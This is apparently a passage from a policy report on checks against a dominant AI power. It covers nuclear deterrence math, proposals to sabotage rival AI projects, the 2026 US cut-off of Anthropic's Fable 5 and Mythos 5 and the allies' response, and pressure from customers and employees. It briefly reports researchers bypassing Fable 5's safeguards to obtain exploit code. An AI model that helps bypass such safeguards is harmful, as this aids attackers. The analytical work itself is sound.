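The two camps also worry about different attackers. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible may not care about its own losses, so defences have to stop almost every attack. A dominant actor that wants money or a military base does care, so weaker parties can protect themselves by ensuring it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Central control might keep dangerous weapons away from groups that want to kill as many people as possible, but it would create a dominant actor and deny everyone else the AI they would need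 to defend themselves against it.

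## Threats of retaliation and sabotage against an AI leader

A country that cannot keep out a stronger attacker may still be able to make it regret attacking. Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie fellow, gave the example of North Korea in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have had little success in making it do things it strongly opposes. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably stop even a state with far better AI from dominating its nuclear rivals.

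A small nuclear arsenal can restrain a much richer state because wealth does not make losing a city more tolerable. Disputes between nuclear states therefore depend less on which is stronger than on which cares more about the outcome and will risk more for it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot safely make demands that threaten Russia's territory or the survival of its government. Nuclear threats over lesser matters are hard to believe, so sanctions and other pressure can still do a nuclear state considerable harm.

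### How sure an attacker would have to be

Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons to survive an attack and hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, works out when a first strike would be worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys every enemy weapon, D the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I the cost of mounting the strike. The attacker gains only if the prize is worth more than

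(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

| Chance of destroying every weapon | Prize needed if retaliation costs 1,000 | Prize needed if retaliation costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 90% | 111 | 11 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.1 |

*Illustration with invented numbers, ignoring the cost of the strike.*

A force that could do 100 units of damage and has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack deters about as well as one that could do 1,000 units but has only a 10 percent chance. A poor country can therefore get a lot of protection by hiding a few weapons well.

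An attacker's uncertainty also grows with each type of weapon it must destroy. If it is 95 percent sure of destroying all of a rival's submarines, and equally sure about the rival's mobile launchers and silos, it is only 86 percent sure of destroying all three, assuming the chances are independent.

The formula treats one surviving missile as no better than a hundred. Many academics think this is roughly right, because even a few warheads would be devastating. American governments have long held a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The disagreement matters most for small arsenals. Destroying 90 percent of 1,500 warheads still leaves 150, but destroying 90 percent of 50 leaves only five, which the attacker's missile defences might stop.

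### What AI would have to achieve

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes, but a defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites an assessment by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. However, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

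AI looks more useful against mobile launchers, the large lorries that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. An attacker would fire nuclear warheads at the whole area where a launcher might be, so software that narrowed this area would reduce the number of warheads needed. But Lalwani points to work by Thomas MacDonald showing that cheap measures such as netting over roads and dummy launchers could help the defender. These measures don't require the defender's AI to be as good as the attacker's.

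Missile defence has to cope with decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered another way, such as by an underwater drone or by smuggling it in beforehand.

An attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. To guard against this, some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken these command systems, but also the least certain. Winter-Levy made that judgement before AI models broke into the UK's hardest simulated network in 2026. But an attacker could not rehearse on the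 real command system without appearing to start a war, and could not be sure that a copy of it was accurate.

Other analysts also doubt that AI could make a disarming strike reliable. Fearon contributed a chapter on nuclear weapons to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he thinks countermeasures could defeat the methods used in such a strike even if the attacker had superintelligence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may help the hiding side more than the searching side because it could make deception much more effective.

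### How a large lead might overcome these obstacles

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost has always been the main obstacle to a disarming strike. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the country relying on missiles to retaliate has a tenfold cost advantage over the one trying to intercept them. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making weapons by about 90%. An interceptor that cost $100,000 would reverse the advantage, provided the other side had no similar AI to make its missiles cheaper.

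The AI leader could then afford radar satellites that watch every ocean, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It might also be more willing to attack, because with very accurate missiles it could use smaller warheads. Pimpale suggests that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

A tenfold saving is a demanding assumption. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend between about half and 70 percent of their budgets on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall only to between a half and a third of current levels. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, even though Pimpale does not assume better robots. Some production spending goes on engineers and overpriced parts, however,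 and Pimpale expects larger savings on military equipment because it involves more paperwork.

Rivals would also see the satellites and interceptors going up and could respond. Winter-Levy thinks software that extracts much more from intelligence the leader already collects would be more dangerous, because nobody outside would notice it. The danger depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened states can adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that extremely rapid improvement could change their conclusion, although a government would still need time to test its plans and would have to trust an AI with its country's survival.

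Adapting also has dangers. Driving launchers faster makes accidents more likely, as does letting junior officers order a launch in case their superiors cannot. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that as disarming strikes become more feasible, nuclear states will move towards hair-trigger alert and become more likely to treat ambiguous signs as an attack.

### Sabotaging the leader before it pulls away

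Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack after it happens. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first state with very advanced AI would dominate all the others, which would leave nobody able to retaliate. On that assumption, a rival has to act before the leader succeeds.

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted that major powers would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give a rival sole control of superintelligence. The methods could range from corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. If every government expected this, none would attempt to dominate the others. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

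Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three steps and estimates the probability of each, using China and the United States as the example. First, China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70 percent). Second, China uses sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent). Third, the United States backs down (60 percent). Multiplying these estimates gives the prediction about a 25 percent chance of being right.

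The arrangement needs states to see each other's progress, but they can spot large data centres much more easily than better algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the strategy's inventors acknowledge. Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arming suggests that a state could then have a reason to attack without evidence of a rival's progress, since it may have missed that evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for foreign governments to watch and disrupt the work.

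States also need to know what would trigger an attack. The proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so there may be no obvious moment when this begins. The leader could also add computing power in steps too small to provoke an attack. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stresses that there must be a level of progress that rivals can detect and stop in time. Abecassis fears that a recursion could be over in days or weeks.

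Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that a threat doesn't need an exact trigger. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. But a rival gains little from testing that limit, whereas an AI developer would approach a vague limit just by continuing its ordinary work.

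### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates a critique he made earlier with two RAND colleagues. He doubts that China or the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are easier to reach, because advanced AI depends on a fragile supply of chips and on enormous data centres that give off too much heat to be put underground easily. They also say most AI companies have lax security. Much of this disagreement is about how many sites an attacker would have to disable. Delaney observes that computing power is now very concentrated, but the leader could later spread its training across many sites.

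Nuclear deterrence also protects the leader's data centres. China would have to expect retaliation for missile strikes on American soil, so its most believable threats are cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, which may do less lasting damage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their strategy to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. However, Iran could not respond to the 2025 bombing with nuclear weapons, whereas China or the United States could respond to an attack that way.

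A rival would limit escalation by starting with small disruptions and increasing them only if the leader pressed on. Each step would show how seriously the rival took the matter and leave time to negotiate. The RAND critics fear that constant suspicion would instead produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would cause this tension anyway.

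Another RAND objection is harder to answer. A threat deters only if defying it leaves a state worse off than obeying. If sabotage would merely destroy the AI project, a state would lose about as much by giving the project up as by being sabotaged, and it would have some chance of finishing first if it carried on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the strategy could be useful even if it failed to deter, because the leader would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might avoid the riskiest methods. That would only delay a dominant actor, but the time might be valuable to the others. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a state would keep going if it expected steadily harsher attacks.

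The threats of retaliation and sabotage partly undermine each other. If a nuclear state is confident that its weapons would still deter a superintelligent rival, it has less reason to risk a war by sabotaging that rival. A state that doubts its deterrent will last has the strongest reason to sabotage.

Mazarr proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI and make their own harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend more resilient AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want states to avoid hardening that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A well-protected data centre gives rivals less reason to strike early, but takes away one of their few means of restraining the leader. Mazarr can accept that loss more easily because he expects superintelligence to arrive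 gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance allows one country to dominate.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the leader should not want to race. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions of those who favour a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival that expected this advantage would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack. It might hold back if it could steal the leader's work, but then the leader would gain no advantage.

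A race also leaves less time to learn how to control a system assumed to be capable of defeating the strongest armies. Even if its few makers controlled it, they could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

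10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above about 11 percent. Inspections would not have to be very reliable to provide that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman think that they are feasible because a superintelligence project would need conspicuous data centres, though they concede that more efficient methods could change this.

This result assumes that racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent confident that its rival would too, and if it were worth 12, the state would race whatever its rival did. A government that believes it can avoid a war and control its AI will assign the higher values. Katzke and Futerman have a good reply to anyone who expects total military dominance and also dismisses the dangers, but they do not show that a confident leader would share their estimates.

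### Who can make these threats

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and some of their deterrents are more fragile than others. Britain relies entirely on submarines, so a breakthrough in detecting submarines could make its deterrent ineffective, whereas Russia also has silos and mobile launchers.

Sabotage requires good intelligence, either skilled hackers or long-range weapons, and some protection against the leader's response. China and Russia have all of these. Delaney suggests that Russia may have the stronger motive, because it cannot hope to catch up in AI as China might. Cheap AI hacking could bring more states into this group, but only if they can get a capable enough model, which the leader may control.

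Most countries can make neither threat. Canada and Japan rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and those weapons don't help them refuse an American demand.

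## How US allies responded when access to frontier models was cut in 2026

Allies that rely on American nuclear weapons also get their most capable AI models from American companies. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to two of those models for two and a half weeks. Euronews (2026) reported that Europeans had long feared Washington could do this but were still unprepared when it happened.

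### From expansion to shutdown

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than human experts. Because criminals could misuse it, Anthropic limited access to Project Glasswing, a programme in which about 50 organisations used the model to search their own software for flaws. They found more than 10,000 serious ones within two months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join once they met the company's security requirements. The countries included Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal. The European Union was also offered access in early June, after weeks of negotiations.

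On 9 June Anthropic released two newer versions of a single underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5, for trusted partners, had fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners working at Anthropic and made no exception for allies. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), it was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

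Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The EU lost its access to Mythos within days of being offered it (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from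 the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but complied the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the US government had individually approved, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this limit and that the company did not want such a process to become permanent. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July.

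### Why the controls ended

Lutnick cited a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for research.

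The new filter is probably only part of the explanation. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave users nothing they could not get from weaker models, the filter removed little danger. Politics in Washington also played a part. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that personality differences had made the clash worse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked with the White House chief of staff to resume contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

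Allies made their case at the G7 summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. A White House official replied that the US president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

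The public record does not show whether allied pressure or the prospect of lost sales changed the decision. Bessent and Lutnick, who were dealing with Anthropic, accompanied President Donald Trump at the summit, so they knew of the allies' complaints. But the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5, nine days after the summit, were American, and Anthropic made its commitments to the US government. Eighteen days was too short for foreign customers to move much of their business elsewhere, so any commercial pressure came mostly from the fear of future losses.

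Some of that pressure may have come from American customers, who lost the models only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that verified nationality could obey a similar order and still serve Americans, so the next cut-off might harm the United States less and last longer.

Allies regained access but got no protection against losing it again. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change", according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

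### National models and computing

Two days after the order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify". He added, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). French President Emmanuel Macron promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down.

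Many of these plans predated the cut-off. The European Commission had already proposed laws to strengthen Europe's cloud, AI and chip industries, and in February 2025 it had announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. Canada had set aside C$2 billion for computing in its 2024 budget. The June order probably made such spending easier to defend, but there is little sign yet that it led to much larger new programmes. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told Newsday (2026) of "a desire to do something about it, whatever that is".

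A gigafactory protects a country against the loss of foreign cloud services, but the country still needs a model to run there, and most of the chips would be American designs. The protection also depends on who owns the site, because the US government could order an American operator to stop serving foreigners.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a February 2026 Chatham House paper, uses "sovereign AI" more broadly to mean strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its interests. Chatham House considers deliberate alignment with either the United States or China the most coherent route for many middle powers. The June order weakens the case for relying on alignment alone, because it treated close allies and rivals alike.

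### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the cheapest way to guard against a cut-off. A government that has downloaded one can keep running it on its own computers, whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) notes that many companies in Europe and the United States have begun to use such models, and that the best ones, particularly those from China, have come much closer to American frontier models.

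How well another model can replace one that is cut off depends on the work. Anthropic's tests suggest that Kimi K2.7 could have replaced Fable 5 for the routine flaw-finding that prompted the order, but it could not have replaced Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. On 2 June the company had predicted that many other developers would have models as good as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. A bank that lost access might therefore have no equivalent for up to a year, though criminals would also lack one during that time.

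Chinese models carry risks of their own. Their developers could stop publishing new versions, or the Chinese government could make them stop. A country would keep the version it had, but that version would fall further behind each month. The models may also have hidden flaws, though users can reduce this risk by testing them and keeping them away from sensitive networks.

### A joint frontier project

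Leicht wants middle powers to build frontier models together. He estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's introduction to an interview with him. That is $125 billion a year, somewhat more than private investors put into AI in the United States in 2024. Leicht compares the project to a warplane, which a country buys because it wants to have one, without expecting to earn the money back.

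He would set it up like a private AI company, with highly paid engineers, enormous computing power and little political interference. Each country would appoint one person to deal with it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar but more modest argument at the G7, that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable.

Leicht expects the United States to resist. It could impose tariffs, share less intelligence, block sales of Nvidia's AI chips or deny the project's engineers American coding tools. The project would be most vulnerable in its first years, when it had spent a great deal but had no model good enough to replace the American ones. The theory of preventive war would predict an attack during this period, although here the attack would be economic.

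### Chokepoints

To get through that period, Leicht suggests threatening to slow or divert supplies that American AI needs. The best-known example is the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. If ASML stopped delivering and servicing them, chipmakers could not expand as planned, and American AI companies would eventually run short of computing power.

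A threat to withhold ASML's machines would work slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running, whereas Washington can withdraw a model in an evening. It would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea before any American company, since ASML sells mainly to chipmakers in Asia. The United States could retaliate because ASML relies on American parts, and the Dutch government has in the past restricted the company's sales to China under American pressure. The Netherlands would bear most of the harm from a threat made on behalf of all the allies, which is a common problem for coalitions.

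In June, allies seem to have relied on persuasion. Stargardter's and Newsday's accounts of the summit describe appeals to American interests and promises to invest at home, but no threat to withhold equipment. A government might keep such a threat private, or save it for something more serious than losing two models after only a few days of access.

Few countries have a chokepoint like ASML. Chatham House advises the others to audit their supply chains for specialist strengths, concentrate investment on one or two, and stop foreign companies from buying them. They could then offer those strengths to AI companies in return for guaranteed long-term access. Offering a trade is less likely to provoke retaliation than making a threat. The strategy takes patience, however. Taiwan, for example, began investing in semiconductors decades before its factories became indispensable.

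### Matching the response to the future

Which of these investments makes sense depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, October 2026) sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

| | Large gap between the best and cheap models | Small gap |
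|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoints that secure continued access | Cheap models, domestic computing and quick adoption |
| **Slow progress** | A joint frontier project, with negotiated access meanwhile | Several suppliers and the ability to switch |

*The variables and the advice on chokepoints are from Winter-Levy. The other entries are inferences from the two variables.*

The Carnegie article calls the combination of fast progress and a large gap "Chokepoint World". In this scenario, access to computing power produces dramatic improvements, and the leading companies learn to stop rivals from copying their models. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict the best systems, particularly those with military uses. A joint project would struggle because a four-year programme begun in 2027 would have to match the models of 2031. Middle powers do better if they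 have something the leader needs immediately.

If progress is fast but the gap is small, losing access to the best model does little harm, because a cheap one will soon be as good. A national frontier model would be a poor investment, because it too would soon be out of date. Countries would gain more from putting AI to use quickly. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommends this approach more generally, arguing that middle powers can still lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. But criminals would have the same cheap models, so countries would also have to fix security flaws in their software quickly.

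Leicht's joint project is best suited to slow progress and a large gap, because the frontier would not move far while the coalition built its model. If progress is slow and the gap is small, AI becomes an ordinary product. A country that can switch suppliers is then fairly safe, and spending $500 billion on a frontier model would be wasteful.

Governments have to choose before they know which of these futures they will get. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that chokepoints are useful in almost all of them, and most useful in those where AI most threatens middle powers. The gap may also vary by task. In June 2026 it was probably small for a ministry using AI to summarise documents and large for a bank using it to search for unknown flaws.

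### Leverage or deeper dependence

Leicht has also proposed a way for allies to gain leverage without replacing American models. In his essay *Alliance Engine*, as Caffarra describes it, American companies supply the AI while Europe supplies factories, industrial data and expertise. Governments would encourage joint ventures and loosen the rules on sharing industrial data. American companies would come to depend on European factories for growth, and on European sites for data centres they could not build at home. Leicht expects neither side to exploit the other, because both would lose by separating.

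Caffarra (2026) objects in her first reply to the essay, *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, that this would extend Europe's dependence from cloud computing to manufacturing. A model that helps run a manufacturer would need to see the company's processes, prices, customer contracts and trade secrets. Once the manufacturer had organised its work around one model and that model's computing service, it could no longer easily leave. The AI company could then demand better terms, and Caffarra doubts that any contract would hold for long after such a change in bargaining power.

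Suppose a manufacturer and an AI company can earn 100 together, and the manufacturer could earn 60 with another supplier. After integration, the disruption of switching would leave the manufacturer only 20 if it went elsewhere. If the AI company can make a final offer, the manufacturer's share falls from 60 to 20. If they bargain patiently by alternating offers, it falls only to 50. Integration that raised their joint earnings to 150 could still leave the manufacturer better off under alternating offers, because it would get 75, but under a final offer it would still get 20.

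Leicht's proposal is therefore more plausible for a large manufacturer that an AI company could not replace than for thousands of small businesses. Caffarra's evidence comes from small European businesses that built themselves around American search engines and app stores, assuming the platforms needed them too. But with two app stores and about two million apps, no single developer had much influence over the terms.

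The June cut-off shows another weakness in Leicht's plan, which is that leverage over an AI company is of limited use when its government makes the decision. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers and objected to the order, but obeyed it within hours. A company that depended heavily on European factories would have more reason to lobby Washington, and Anthropic's talks with officials did help end the restrictions. But Anthropic succeeded by making promises to the US government, and the promises made in a future dispute might not favour its foreign partners.

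Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and doubts that it needs the newest American models. The strength of that position depends on how much better frontier models are at industrial work. European manufacturers give up little by staying independent if an open-weight model can run a production line nearly as well as the best American one, but otherwise they may lose business to competitors that use the better model. Leicht's two proposals are also more compatible than his critics acknowledge, because a joint frontier model would give manufacturers an alternative and so strengthen their position in any partnership with an American company.

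### Keeping a choice without matching the leader

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve meaningful technological agency. Keeping an alternative available can cost much less than matching either country. As with payment systems, an alternative to a near-monopoly can be valuable even if it serves only a small part of the market.

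A country can limit the cost of alternatives by keeping them only for the parts of the AI supply chain where a cut-off would do harm soonest. Access to a model that runs on the developer's computers can end within hours. Chips that a country already owns keep working for years, so a ban on new ones gives it more time to respond. On this reasoning, the first priority is a tested open-weight model on computers that domestic organisations control, and domestic chip production can wait. A hospital could still use the best American model every day, provided it had practised switching to the weaker open-weight model.

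This kind of fallback works for services that only need to keep running. It is much less adequate for cyber defence, because a model good enough for ordinary use may miss flaws that an attacker with a better model can find.

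## Customers, employees and citizens as checks within a country

A dominant company or government also relies on customers, employees and citizens in its own country. Their power to restrain it depends largely on how soon other people, or an AI, could replace them.

### Customers

Most businesses that buy AI could leave their supplier fairly quickly. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". About 80 percent of it came from businesses, and by April 2026 more than 1,000 customers were spending at a rate of over $1 million a year. Some were unhappy with the cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a company that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's model Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company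 Mill, told Axios that some open models were as good "without the price tag". Despite these complaints, Anthropic was on track for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue.

Switching costs help explain why so many customers stayed. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months but that switching costs persist. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had 54 percent of the enterprise coding market, and customers had built it into the systems they use to test and release software. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes said Anthropic needed to become so deeply integrated that customers would find it almost impossible to switch.

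Suppose a company could run an open-weight model for 10 a year, and the leader's model is worth 40 a year more to the company. Switching to the open-weight model would cost 60, or 30 a year spread over two years. The leader can then charge up to 80 a year. If the leader's advantage halves every nine months, it is worth 10 a year after 18 months, but the leader can still charge up to 50.

| Customer | Highest price now | Highest price after 18 months |
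|---|---|---|
| Switching costs 30 a year | 80 | 50 |
| Switching costs 5 a year | 55 | 25 |
| New customer with nothing to switch | 50 | 20 |

*Illustration with invented numbers.*

These prices fall only if the leader releases nothing better in the meantime. If the leader improves its models as fast as its rivals do, it keeps its advantage, and customers can strengthen their position only by keeping their switching costs low.

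In 2026, business customers got Anthropic to change a rule, but it was a safety rule. When the company released Fable 5 in June, it began keeping data for 30 days, even from businesses whose data it had promised not to store, so that it could detect attacks spread over many separate requests. According to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them without breaking privacy rules. Many of these customers could not legally accept the requirement, so Anthropic had little reason to think they were bluffing.

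In August Anthropic admitted that its rule requiring data logs posed risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already testing a way to monitor misuse without keeping customers' data. Anthropic dropped the rule in early September.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new system, which lets businesses store the data themselves. Software still looks for misuse but sends its warnings to the customer. This works well if a thief has stolen an employee's password, but badly if the customer is misusing the model. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 with no data retention, giving up monitoring that it had called essential. Individual subscribers gained nothing from the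 change, because Anthropic already stored their data and no single subscriber matters much to its revenue.

Customers restrain a company mainly on price, confidentiality and other things that affect them directly. They have little reason to leave over a danger that falls mostly on other people.

### Employees

Top AI researchers are harder to replace than most customers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies competing for them in 2025 offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep such people.

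In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI staff say they helped persuade their company to stop resisting regulation. It later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said the technology's rapid progress ultimately drove the company's policy. Public hostility to AI was also growing, so pressure from staff was probably one cause among several.

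Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had worked there for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. His departure is very unlikely to have slowed Anthropic's research, but his announcement drew more than 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

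Jan Leike had made a very similar statement when he left OpenAI in 2024, and it drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that Coxon had a more receptive audience because most Americans had since turned against new data centres. A resignation can therefore put political pressure on a company even if the employee is easy to replace.

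David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He objected to the company's habit of releasing a system and then fixing problems as they appear, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

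Five days later, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, called on everyone at frontier companies who prioritises safety to leave. He argued that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He could also offer researchers an alternative in LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

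The usual objection to leaving is that it gives up influence. Bengio grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who fear that less conscientious people would replace them. If the most worried people leave first, as the Nigerian railway's most demanding customers did when they switched to lorries, those who remain may object less. Hubinger's statement also carried weight because he still worked at Anthropic.

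Employees' influence from inside a company has limits too. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the argument that safety-minded staff should stay so that they can raise the alarm at a critical moment, partly because companies would probably show the most important information only to senior researchers. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that people who justify their work by saying rivals would do it worse have a reason to think badly of those rivals. Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in the summer, came to believe that this distrust had made cooperation between the companies harder.

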